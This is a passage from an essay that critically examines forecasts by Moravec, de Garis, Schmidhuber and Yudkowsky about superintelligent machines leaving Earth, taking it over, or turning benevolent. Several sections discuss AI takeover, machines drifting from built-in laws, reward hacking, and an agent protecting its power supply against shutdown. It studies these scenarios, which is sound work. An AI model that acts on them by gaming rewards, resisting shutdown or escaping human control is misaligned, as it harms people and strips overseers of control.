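Platt interviewed Moravec in 1995 and objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the whole system seemed unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable. He said that everything would depend on how people built it, and that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

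The system has another weak point. To win customers, the companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology, and Moravec expected them to nudge people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and write their laws. A company that can influence what people buy can probably also persuade them to support a lower rate of corporation tax. The built-in laws could forbid this, but only if voters thought to demand it, and the companies would already be influencing what voters thought.

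Companies would then move research off the planet, because people on Earth would tax large and dangerous facilities heavily while competition for customers would require larger and more dangerous research. Space has sunlight and raw materials, and nobody lives nearby. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where the colony would build a laboratory from local rock and radio new designs home.

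Some people would leave as well. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec speculated about replacing every part of a person's body and brain with something better, and saw that anyone who did this could become very dangerous. As a compromise, he proposed letting people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human being, along with their vote, pension and right to live on Earth. In return they would receive complete freedom and a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space.

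The arrangement breaks down when a parent company on Earth goes bankrupt and its laboratory in space keeps running. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He calls these laboratories and the former humans Exes. An orphaned laboratory still has its built-in laws, but they deal with people and taxes, which it rarely encounters. As it redesigns itself, with no voters to direct the changes, the laws matter less and less. This can happen without any machine rebelling, since companies often go bankrupt and Moravec's own rules required competition.

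### Competition in space

In 1993 Moravec thought an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its matter, energy and useful thoughts reorganised to serve another's goals. But he expected most conflicts to end in compromise or merger. He also expected most Exes to remain decent, because beings that live for ages and remember billions of others have good reason to protect their reputations. In the interview with Platt, he gave another reason for peace: "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces."

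These are sensible reasons for machines of similar strength to behave well towards one another. A machine keeps its promises so that it will have partners in future, and avoids war because a rival could profit from it. Neither reason gives much protection to a village on Earth, which has little to trade and could not damage a machine enough to tempt a third machine to attack it. Some Exes might refuse to deal with a neighbour that mistreated the weak, but Moravec did not argue that they would. He thought that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before becoming Exes might routinely be among those eaten.

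Moravec had explained in 1992 why the competition would consume so much. As machines filled the empty parts of space, success would depend on using the same matter in ever more refined ways, until all activity in the inhabited universe was useful computation. He estimated that a human mind needs about 10^15 bits, or 10^18 with a simulated body and surroundings, so a simulated city of a million people needs 10^24. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the 10^56 atoms of the solar system would store 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 such cities.

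Few of the inhabitants would be human for long. An uploaded person who kept a simulated body would be like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, and would have a strong economic reason to replace one human feature after another. People who stayed on Earth would remain human only until the machines arrived.

### How long the Earth has

Moravec gave no number of years for this interval. In 1993 he placed the comfortable retirement around 2050 and the age of the Exes from 2100 onwards. He wrote reassuringly that superintelligence could grow for "a very long time before making the barest mark on the galaxy". But the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so machines could use up everything around one of them without leaving a noticeable mark on the rest. Two years later, in Platt's account, he expected the machines to quickly use up the local materials and all the available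 sunlight. Finney's summary is no more exact about the interval, with the peace lasting "for some time" while the machines' skills matured.

The Earth's protection would also weaken. The companies defending it would be the tame ones, kept safe to live with by high taxes and strict laws. Moravec expected the space frontier to develop faster because it had neither. If both sides started out equal, but the machines in space doubled their power every year and the Earth's defenders every two years, the machines in space would be about a thousand times as powerful after twenty years.

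Platt asked what the expansion would look like. Moravec described a sphere of computing matter inside a shell of robots, growing outwards until it reached the Earth, and visible only as "a region of space glowing warmly". He said the takeover would be "swift and painless". Platt's explanation was that the machines would be so much more intelligent than people that people would not realise what was happening to them. That would also leave people no chance to bargain.

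### Why Moravec accepted the ending

Moravec, who also compared the robots to children, told Platt that they were much more likely than biological children to resurrect people. He argued that humans who stayed as they were would not survive indefinitely, because an ice age, an incurable disease, a change in the Sun or a large comet would eventually cause a disaster that only a radically changed humanity could survive. He also found the present arrangement dull. He asked, "Do we really want more of what we have now?" and spoke of "the same old human soap opera".

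The comparison with children leaves out how the older generation dies. Parents usually die of age or illness, not because their children kill them to take their place. In Moravec's forecast, the takeover kills people who would otherwise have gone on living, some of them children themselves. The argument from disasters shows that humanity needs some way to survive a comet strike, but not that being overrun by machines is better than the strike, except for people who have already become machines or who count the machines as themselves.

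Moravec's hope of resurrection depends on his view that a personality is a pattern that can move from one piece of hardware to another. He illustrated this with a failing brain that doctors replace bit by bit, so that the patient's thoughts never stop. Someone who accepts that example may still doubt the resurrection, because a simulation run long after a woman's death does not continue her life in the same way. Moravec expected the machines to replay the past many times, with some replays accurate and others "artistically enhanced", depending on the machine's purposes. A machine could then run three versions of the woman at once, and it would decide what happens to each. They cannot all be her, and it's unclear why any one of them should be.

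Platt asked about people who did not want this future. Moravec answered that they would get used to it, and that the market would let everyone choose whether to buy each new kind of robot. But people who refuse every robot still can't opt out of the expansion, which begins with other people's purchases and reaches everyone. Moravec also said that people like him had no more influence on progress than mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. If so, nobody can blame him for that progress, but being unable to stop it is no reason to welcome it.

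Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific" in a review essay. Platt suspected that Moravec liked radical change because ordinary life bored him. That may explain Moravec's cheerfulness, but it does not affect his forecast, which he considered at least 50 per cent probable.

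### De Garis's artilects

Moravec thought that built-in laws would hold on Earth but lose their force in space. De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, doubted that they would hold anywhere. He accepted that people could build intelligent, completely obedient machines, but he did not count these as artilects. He worried about machines that could modify themselves through "Darwinian" experiments, trying random changes and keeping those that worked.

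De Garis reasoned that every mind has some top-level structures that evaluate everything else in it, with nothing above them to evaluate them. If an artilect changes those structures, it has no standard left for telling whether the change was an improvement. In living things the standard is survival, and he thought that artilects might have no alternative. Over many such changes, their "moral circuits" might lose all sympathy for humans. If materials then ran short, the artilects might decide to remove the inferior species that consumed the most.

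A good reply to this is that a machine that cares about people has a reason not to make changes that might stop it caring, just as a devoted father would refuse a pill that might make him indifferent to his sons. It could copy itself, test a change on the copy and reject the change if the copy behaved worse. But these precautions work only if the machine can foresee or detect the effect of a change, and de Garis supposed that it often could not. A cautious machine would also improve more slowly than a reckless one, and so might lose out to it.

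De Garis suggested two reasons why artilects would leave the Earth. The first was that each experiment might produce a new immortal being that used up scarce resources. The artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or migrate into the cosmos in search of more resources. The second was that they would have some trillion trillion other stars to choose from. He thought they were unlikely to want to stay on "this provincial little planet" and more likely to leave, perhaps to look for other ultraintelligent beings. Schmidhuber later expected something similar.

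The first reason explains why only some artilects would leave. A farming family that sends two sons abroad because the land cannot feed everyone still keeps the farm. The second reason might apply to all artilects if they all wanted to travel, but the number of other stars means only that there is plenty to see elsewhere. A mind that could copy itself could explore other stars and also stay here.

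De Garis also considered sending the Cosmists away before they built any artilects. Whole populations of their scientists and technicians could move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and "suffer the consequences". He saw that this might not satisfy the Terrans, whom he then called "Terras", because the artilects might choose to come back. Their superior minds could easily overcome any defences the Terrans had prepared.

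In a 2001 draft of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis considered the objection that artilects would respect people as their parents. He granted that they might, but said nobody could be certain. They might also become so much more intelligent than people that they would regard human survival with "supreme indifference". He pointed out that people swat mosquitoes even when they know that a mosquito consists of billions of cells, each as complicated as a city, and that no twentieth-century scientist could have built one. He admitted he was torn, because the prospect of building godlike beings filled him with religious awe but some of the possible results terrified him.

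### A war over whether to build them

By 2008 the machines' departure had become one of the Terrans' hopes. De Garis wrote that Terran politicians would need to hope for the best, for example that the artilects would leave "in search of bigger things and ignore puny humans", and also prepare for the worst, by which he meant exterminating the Cosmists before any artilect existed.

He set out the arguments he expected from each side. The Cosmists would say that human concerns look small in a universe billions of years old, that building artilects gives scientists a religion with awe but no superstition, and that humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone to something higher. They would also say that nobody can stop artilects from being built, because people are curious by nature, the industry will be the largest in the world, and the American and Chinese militaries will not dare to fall behind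 each other. These last points are reasons to believe that people will build artilects, not that they should, so a Terran could accept them all and conclude that the danger was greater than he had thought.

The main Terran argument is the survival of the species. De Garis expected Terrans to add that artilects built by trial and error would be too complex to predict, and that the Cosmists were selfish to risk the lives of billions of people without their consent. Terrans would also be horrified by the thought of their own children becoming artilects, so they would oppose a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains. Some Cyborgs hope this would end the quarrel, since everyone could become an artilect. De Garis thought it would bring the war closer, because Terrans would see their neighbours becoming the enemy.

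His figure for the artilects' superiority compares only raw processing speed. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections that signal up to 10 times a second, which makes 10^16 bits per second. A handheld device that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a quadrillionth of a second could process 10^40 bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. He conceded that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's rate but still far from intelligent, and he expected neuroscience to supply what was missing.

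De Garis expected war because the Terrans could not win once artilects existed, so they would have to attack before any were built. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. As household robots grew cleverer each year, he expected panic, then the murder of company heads and the burning of factories, and finally a worldwide Terran coup that the Cosmists would be ready for. The Terrans would have little reason to start killing if they were sure that artilects would leave and never trouble anyone, so his prediction of war assumes that people could not count on this.

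De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of war deaths. By his figures, the Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second World War 50 to 100 million. The toll rose fifty to a hundred times in about 130 years, and the same rise again would bring it to between 2.5 and 10 billion by the 2070s. He picked these three wars because they were the largest, and no war since 1945 has come near the trend. The extrapolation also estimates only how bad a war might be if the pattern held, not whether one will happen.

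### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, even though highly advanced ones might choose to exterminate it. The vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He concluded that this near-even split would make the coming conflict all the more bitter.

The votes show that in those rooms, a large share of the people who had just heard about the risk of extinction were willing to take it, though one might have expected almost everyone to refuse. The votes are poor evidence about anyone else. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and these people voted after listening for an hour or so to a speaker who was building artificial brains himself. He did not report how many people voted or where. If exactly half of a large population said yes, random audiences of thirty would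 still split 60/40 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so the differences between his audiences may be due to chance.

Voters could also answer only yes or no, and they were not told how large the risk was. Someone who imagined a one per cent chance of extinction and someone who imagined fifty per cent could both vote yes, despite disagreeing widely about the danger. De Garis noticed that most people were, like him, highly ambivalent, and such an audience can split evenly without containing two hostile camps. Voters were not asked whether they would fight for their answer, or whether they thought the artilects would stay on Earth.

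### Two ways for space to become dangerous

Finney wrote his 1997 comparison of Moravec and de Garis after *Wired* interviewed de Garis. He noticed that in both men's accounts the machines or their makers escape from Earth, but that de Garis expected violence much sooner. In de Garis's version, the Cosmists go into space to build their artilects safely, and the Terrans follow to destroy them, so the Cosmists need weapons as soon as possible.

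This would change what kind of machine develops in space. Moravec's orphaned laboratories began as research departments with human laws in their minds, and for a while they had no conflict with anyone on Earth. The makers of de Garis's artilects would be under attack, so they would want machines that fight well and would have little time to test them. A machine that began as a weapon against Earth might take longer to lose interest in the planet than one that began by designing kitchen robots.

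Moravec and de Garis thought the machines would probably leave Earth, or at least might, but neither thought this would make people safe. Moravec expected the machines' growth to bring them back, and de Garis could not rule out that they would choose to return. The distance would help people only if they could use the time to prepare. Moravec's defenders would fall further behind each year, and an artilect could easily overcome anything de Garis's Terrans prepared.

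## Schmidhuber's curious machines and why he expects them to lose interest in humans

Jürgen Schmidhuber agrees with Moravec and de Garis that machines will go into space, but he expects a better outcome for people than they do. Unlike them, he has a mathematical theory of what makes a machine curious or bored, which he developed between 1990 and 2010 and used to build programs. Part of his forecast follows from this theory, but most of the reassuring parts do not.

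FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects his replies to Reddit readers in March 2015. He told them that as a boy he wanted to be a physicist like his hero Einstein, but then realised that he could achieve more by building an artificial scientist much smarter than himself and letting it do the remaining work.

### A reward for learning

Schmidhuber's programs learn by reinforcement: they try actions and come to prefer the ones that earn rewards. Usually a programmer decides what earns a reward, such as reaching the exit of a maze. If rewards are rare, the program has almost nothing to learn from, because every wrong turn scores zero.

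Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, observed that a baby learns even when it is not thirsty, by moving its eyes, fingers and tongue to see what happens. It soon gets bored with things it understands well and with things it does not understand at all. Artificial curiosity gives a machine a similar habit by rewarding it for improving its own model of the world.

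A good model lets a machine record its experience in fewer bits. Suppose a machine has filmed a thousand falling apples. It can store the position of every apple in every frame, but once it knows the law of gravity, it needs to store only where and when each apple began to fall, plus small corrections for wind. Schmidhuber (2008) described physics this way in *Driven by Compression Progress*. Newton's law compressed many observations, and Einstein's theory compressed them further by explaining cases where Newton's predictions were slightly wrong.

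The machine keeps a complete record of what it has observed and done, while a learning algorithm searches for models that compress the record better. When the model improves, the machine earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here t counts time steps, and h(≤t+1) is the machine's whole history up to step t+1. The model before the latest learning is p(t), and the model after it is p(t+1). C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to record history h using model p, including the bits that describe the model itself. The curiosity reward is r(t+1). Schmidhuber allowed for other ways of comparing the two values of C, but subtraction is the most obvious.

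Suppose a robot's raw history is 1,000 bits long, and its model can record it in 900. The robot then discovers that one of its sensors repeats the same pattern every minute, and its new model needs only 600 bits. Its reward is the number of bits saved, 900 − 600 = 300. If it keeps studying the same history and finds nothing more, the record stays at 600 bits and the reward is zero, however good the model is.

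The model's own length has to count, because otherwise the robot could copy its whole history into the model and the history would appear fully explained. The old and new models also have to encode the same history. Suppose the robot records another 200 bits while it is learning, so that the old model would now need 1,080 bits and the new one needs 720, a saving of 360. Comparing the old model's 900 bits for the shorter history with the new model's 720 for the longer one would show a saving of only 180.

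Another part of the program, the controller, chooses the robot's actions to maximise the total reward the robot can expect over the rest of its life. It therefore looks for experiences that the model will soon get better at explaining.

Schmidhuber wanted machines to be curious for a practical reason. He wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems, and he assumed that a machine with a better explanation of its past would solve them faster. He set aside the possibility that curiosity might be harmful and "kill the cat". Although curiosity is a means to an end for the designer, a machine rewarded only for learning pursues learning for its own sake, as the reassuring version of the claim requires.

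### Why darkness and noise are both boring

In this theory, an observation is beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to record it, and interesting while the number of bits needed is falling. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, concluded that "known beauty is boring". An interesting song has a pattern that the listener is about to catch, unlike a song he has just heard ten times in a row or one so strange that he can hear no pattern in it.

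A robot that always sits in the dark can soon predict everything it will see, so it has nothing left to learn. A robot watching a screen full of white noise also learns nothing, because it can't predict any of it. However long it studies 1,000 bits of pure noise, it still needs about 1,000 bits to record them, so it gets no reward.

Whether something is noise to a robot depends on how the robot learns. The digits of pi look random, and a robot that only counted how often each digit came up would treat them as noise. A robot that could search for short programs might find one that computes every digit, and would earn a very large reward for finding it.

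A machine can also learn which kinds of things tend to be interesting. Schmidhuber imagined a world of red and blue boxes, where every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. The machine soon loses interest in each red box it opens, but it learns the simple rule of opening the next one. *Formal Theory of Fun & Creativity* (2010), the abstract of a talk on the same theory, describes such discoveries as "temporarily surprising (but eventually boring)".

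### How curious programs behave

Schmidhuber's first curious machine, in 1990, rewarded the program for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that it would improve wherever its predictions were bad. In 1991 he rewarded improvement instead, because a program rewarded for errors will stay with whatever it can never predict. In a 1997 version, two programs bet against each other on the results of experiments that either could propose, so each gained reward by knowing something the other did not.

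Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the error-based version because it is easy to run on a large scale. They trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with no reward for points. Agents with one version of this curiosity still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the software running the game.

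The agents also learned to avoid dying, though they weren't penalized for it. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Burda and colleagues suspected that the high scores were partly due to game design, because designers build games to lead a player from one novelty to the next. In a few games, curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

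Burda and colleagues then tested the weakness Schmidhuber had identified in 1991. Their maze had nine rooms, with a reward in the last. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and let the agent change the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, because each channel change produced another picture the agent had failed to predict. In some long runs, the agents still learned to reach the reward.

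Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. Their agent uses one neural network to predict what it will see next and another to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference between that estimate and the first network's current error. In one test, some images always led to the same next image and others led to a random one. The agent's reward for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps, and a method that rewards unfamiliar sights kept favoring the random images.

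The advantage was largest where there was noise to avoid. Hou and colleagues measured what share of the possible combinations of position and speed each agent reached in Mountain Car, a simple driving task. Without noise, their agent reached 76.5 per cent, a smaller share than four of the other methods did. When agents could choose to see random readings, theirs still reached 67 per cent, while an agent with error-based curiosity fell from 91 per cent to 13.

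These agents' interest also faded in the way Schmidhuber predicts. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the curiosity reward shrank as the agent ran out of new things to see, then jumped when the agent entered a new area after about 20 million steps.

In June 2026, Mittal and Gupta proved in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* that such rewards add up to real improvement if the agent loses reward when its model gets worse, and if progress is measured against fixed test data that the agent can't select or alter. With a finite set of test questions, this holds to within a margin of error. Suppose a robot forgets its discovery, so that its model needs 900 bits again instead of 600, and then relearns it. If its program ignores the loss, the robot can earn 300 each time it repeats this, forever. If the program subtracts 300 for forgetting, the robot gains nothing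 overall.

Under those conditions, a robot can get only a limited reward from noise. Suppose it expects a coin to land heads nine times in ten, but the coin is fair. Because it uses short codes for heads and long ones for tails, it needs an average of about 1.74 bits to encode each toss. Once it learns that the coin is fair, it needs 1 bit, the minimum for any model, so it can never save more than 0.74 bits per toss.

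In one experiment, Mittal and Gupta let a program practise on 24 kinds of learnable puzzle and 8 kinds of noise. When they rewarded it for prediction errors, it spent half of its practice on noise. When they rewarded it for progress on the fixed test, it spent 22 per cent on noise, only slightly less than the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Its final accuracy was also only slightly better than with random choice, at 38.7 per cent against 37.6.

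Schmidhuber's formula measures progress on a history that the agent's actions have helped to produce, rather than on fixed test data. When Mittal and Gupta measured progress on the agent's own stream of data, they got about forty times the figure from the fixed test. A machine that cared only about such rewards might invent patterns that were easy to learn, learn them, and invent more. Schmidhuber would not call all of this cheating, since he counts composers and pure mathematicians among those who make new patterns for the joy of it. But it means a machine can be curious in his sense without wanting to understand the universe.

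### From monkey-level AI to the galaxy

Schmidhuber gave his fullest forecast in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote for a 2017 conference in Berlin. He estimated that computers become about ten times faster per dollar every five years, and thought that at that rate artificial neural networks as large as the human cortex would be fairly cheap in 25 years. He expected curious AIs to become as smart as a small animal first, then a monkey, and soon after that a person. He expected many of them to invent their own goals and improve themselves until they reached the limits of physics.

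Schmidhuber wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated by life, at least as long as they did not fully understand it, but that most would be more interested in the opportunities for robots and software in space. He expected robot factories in the asteroid belt to build copies of themselves and transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. Once transmitters and receivers were in place, AIs could travel between them by radio at the speed of light.

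In an interview with The Hindu in Berlin that year, Schmidhuber said that machines in general would be "super interested in us". In the essay, however, most machines are more interested in something else. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that the machines' interest will protect people.

Humans play no significant part in this expansion. Schmidhuber thought people who uploaded their minds would have to change beyond recognition to compete with the other AIs. He wrote, "But that's OK", and urged readers to see human civilisation as one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. Like Tsiolkovsky and Kurzweil, he welcomed the outcome because of where he thought the universe was going.

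He had explained on Reddit in 2015 why he was not afraid of very smart AIs. He argued that people take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with, so politicians are interested in other politicians, children in children of the same age, and goats in other goats. Very smart AIs would likewise be interested mostly in one another. He repeated his comparison with ants, but conceded that humans do kill "the few that invade our homes". He also noted that the thin layer of the Earth where people live is full of oxygen, which makes many robots rust, and asked why advanced robots should care much for such a "puny territory". He called himself an optimist.

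In The Hindu, Schmidhuber used frogs as his example instead of ants. He said people should be afraid of others "when you share goals and have to fight for it". He gave this as the reason a man's worst enemy is another man, though his best friend is also a man or a woman. On this view, machines and humans would have little to fight about because they would want different things.

### How long machines would study people

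If machines are curious in Schmidhuber's sense, it follows from his theory that they will find people interesting for a while. Human life is full of patterns that a new machine doesn't know but could learn. Once it had learned them, it would get no reward for studying them further.

However, the machine could lose interest in people long before it understood them, because a curious controller compares its options. Schmidhuber wrote that it gets bored with a subject if another subject takes less effort to make sense of. If a machine could save a million bits an hour by studying human history and two million by studying neutron stars, it would study neutron stars, even if it had barely begun to study history. It might return to history when neutron stars became harder to learn about.

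The fascination could also last much longer than he expected, because people keep doing new things. A historian who understood everything that happened before 1900 would still have plenty to learn from the twentieth century. For the machines to lose interest completely, people would have to become predictable in every way that mattered to the machines' models. A machine might still be unable to predict what a girl in Lagos will write in her diary tonight, but it would have no interest in finding out if the entry wouldn't improve its model.

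The machine would then get no reward for studying people, so it would have no reason to harm them or look after them. The machine in the world of boxes learns to open the next red box, and its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the boxes it has already opened.

A machine that stayed interested in humans would not necessarily treat them well. When The Hindu asked whether AI could learn morals, Schmidhuber compared it to raising children. Parents let children play, explore and be curious, but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. He was explaining how machines could pick up human values, but in his example a child who is curious about ants still burns them. He also said that nobody can prove that such children will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents.

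### Interest in equals

Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity gives some support to the idea that machines would be more interested in one another than in humans. Other machines would behave in new ways that were hard to predict but not random, as his two betting programs did in 1997. But a machine might find a much cleverer one as unpredictable as white noise and learn more from something simpler, just as an entomologist can study ants for forty years and discover something new every year.

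The reason Schmidhuber gave on Reddit has little to do with learning. A politician watches other politicians because they can vote for her bill or take her seat, and she would keep watching them even if they had nothing left to teach her. This interest is instrumental, and it extends to anyone who can help or hinder her, including journalists, donors and the caretaker with the keys to the hall.

Humans could hinder a curious machine by switching it off. Its controller tries to maximise rewards over the rest of its life, and Schmidhuber noted that this goal takes into account the possibility of extending that life. If a machine expects to save a million bits a day, switching it off for a year would deprive it of 365 million bits. The agents that avoided dying in Atari games behaved this way on a small scale. Even a superintelligent machine that had lost all interest in studying people might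 pay close attention to those who could reach its power supply.

### Shared goals and invaded homes

Schmidhuber's rule about conflict is separate from the theory of curiosity, and it doesn't distinguish between different ways of sharing a goal. Parents who both want their son to recover from an illness share a goal and have no reason to fight over it. Two drivers who each want the last parking space do have a reason to fight, even if their final goals have nothing in common, because both need the same space.

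Ants that invade a home are in the same position as the drivers. A woman who poisons them doesn't see them as her equals, and she wants a clean kitchen while they want the sugar in it. If wanting the same kitchen counts as sharing a goal, humans and machines could easily share goals too. If it doesn't, the rule is false, because people kill ants without sharing any goals with them.

So people's safety would depend on how much of the world the machines treated as their home. Schmidhuber expected them to transform the whole solar system. The only reason he gave for them to leave Earth out was that they would not care much for it, but indifference alone would not stop them from transforming it too.

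The accidental extinctions Schmidhuber acknowledged do not fit the rule either, because they can happen without any conflict. The people who cleared a forest may not have wanted anything its beetles had, but the beetles died out anyway.

The preference for space is also a separate assumption, since machines with almost any goal would want the energy there. Under the theory of curiosity alone, a machine would go wherever it could learn the most for the least effort. For some time, that might be Earth, because of its living things and libraries.

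### Goals that users choose

All of this assumes that the machines are curious, but in 2011 Schmidhuber gave a reason to expect that many would have other goals. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it. Schmidhuber quoted one of his papers, which states that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed".

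The passage concerns the Gödel machine, a self-improving program whose design Schmidhuber published in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help it achieve its goals. The design works with any utility function. He expected that once somebody published a practical version, many users would give their machines many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which machines multiplied and came to dominate. On which values are good, he wrote that "the survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values".

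This is hard to reconcile with the rule he gave in 2017, because here different goals lead to conflict. It also does not favor curiosity, since the machine would improve itself equally well whether a user gave it a utility function that rewards learning or one that rewards making money.

Competition might then remove the machines that learn for pleasure. Suppose one kind of machine uses part of its energy on questions with no practical use and grows in number by 9 per cent a year, while another kind uses all its energy for growth and grows by 10 per cent. If they start out equal, after a thousand years there will be about nine thousand of the second kind for each of the first. Curiosity would survive if it added enough growth to make up for the energy it used, for example by leading to better power stations. But then a machine that studied physics only to build power stations would do just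 as well, and it would stop studying when it had learned enough.

Schmidhuber repeated this view in Scientific American. He thought it unrealistic to expect a single AI to dominate everything, and predicted a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting utility functions, each trying to survive amid "intense competition and collaboration". Although this variety makes it more likely that some machines will be kind, it reduces the chance that all of them will leave. If each of a thousand machines independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the Earth alone, the chance that they all would do so would be only about 37 per cent. Rivals might restrain a machine that wanted the Earth, but they would need a reason to.

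In 2015 a Reddit reader quoted the passage about friendly AI and asked whether Schmidhuber still believed it, and whether anyone who found such a recipe should keep it secret. Schmidhuber replied by asking whether it would be better for one person to have the recipe. He guessed that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come from other humans, because they have similar goals. But by his own account, humans would choose many of the machines' goals. A machine that a man built to get his neighbour's land, for example, would not be indifferent to the neighbour.

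On Reddit he also guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" that were curious and pursued their own goals. Two years later, he told The Hindu that artificial systems were in one sense under control, because after a self-driving car crashes, engineers can trace how the neurons in its network influenced one another, whereas a human driver may lie. Such an investigation could help engineers prevent another crash, but only if they could still change the machine after the first one.

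Schmidhuber gave few probabilities. When asked in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "Low for the next few months." When asked how AI compared with other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology, he guessed that its risks were less predictable. In 2015, a reader asked where machine learning would be in twenty years. He predicted much faster computers and far more capable neural networks, but said he had "no idea what is going to happen" to society. He compared one person predicting the future of humankind to a single neuron predicting what its brain will do.

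## The hope that greater intelligence brings benevolence

Schmidhuber's curious machines would have no reason to look after people once they had learned all they could from them. A kind machine would still have a reason, and several writers have argued that intelligence itself would make machines kind. Tipler made this argument about the minds at the end of his universe. Some writers thought machines would discover that kindness is right, while others thought kindness would benefit the machines. James Lovelock thought that machines and living things would need the same planet.

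### Moral discovery

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager who later co-founded an AI safety institute, announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on a mailing list. Following Vinge, he called the arrival of minds smarter than humans the Singularity. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that the essay would show how incomprehensible such minds would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

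Another subscriber doubted that life could have one meaning for everybody, writing that to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, answered that most goals are instrumental. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, which he wants so that his nose will stop itching. Human goals ultimately serve ones that evolution installed without any justification. A much smarter mind, he argued, would question all its goals and look for one that justified itself, and such a goal would hold for every mind. Until the machine found that goal, its purpose would be to find it. He concluded that these minds "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

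In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover the true ones.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby to some degree moved to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would defeat any motive that conflicted with it.
5. One of the moral truths is that killing or mistreating humans is wrong.
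6. Therefore, a superintelligence would not kill or mistreat humans.

The argument needs both moral realism, the claim that there are moral truths, and moral internalism, the claim that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. If realism is false, a machine might sincerely judge that it ought to fill the world with postage stamps, and no fact would make that judgement wrong, so more intelligence would not correct it. If internalism is false, a machine might know for certain that killing is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it.

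If someone agrees that slashing tyres is wrong but slashes them without a qualm, internalists say that he does not really judge it wrong and is only repeating what other people call wrong. This may well be true of him, but the same answer applies to a machine. It could predict exactly which acts people would condemn, and explain why, without ever making a moral judgement of its own, so internalism could be true without making anyone safer.

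Years later, Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of claims, including "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false", and asked which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed that the other statements meant roughly the same. They differ, because an internalist can also expect dangerous machines, for example if he thinks there are no moral truths for them to find.

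Internalism also implies only that moral judgements motivate to some degree. A man may sincerely think he ought to give his bonus to famine relief, feel some desire to do so, and still spend it on a boat. In his 1996 post, Yudkowsky recognised that the outcome would depend on whether the discovered goal could override the built-in ones. He therefore opposed giving machines fixed laws of robotics, which might stop them from doing what they had found to be right.

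Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) argued in *Singularity Analysis* that a mind that keeps redesigning itself will lose any goal it cannot justify. He reasoned that once an arbitrary goal fades, no reasoning will bring it back, but a machine can always rediscover a rational goal. He gave an 85 per cent chance that rational goals were certain to prevail beyond some level of intelligence, at least in machines that humans could design.

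But the machine still loves stamps when it decides whether to let that love fade. It can protect that goal by testing changes on a copy first, as a kind machine could protect its kindness. Learning that a goal has no deeper justification also doesn't make the goal disappear. The man with the itching nose may accept that evolution gave him the itch for no good reason and still want a tissue.

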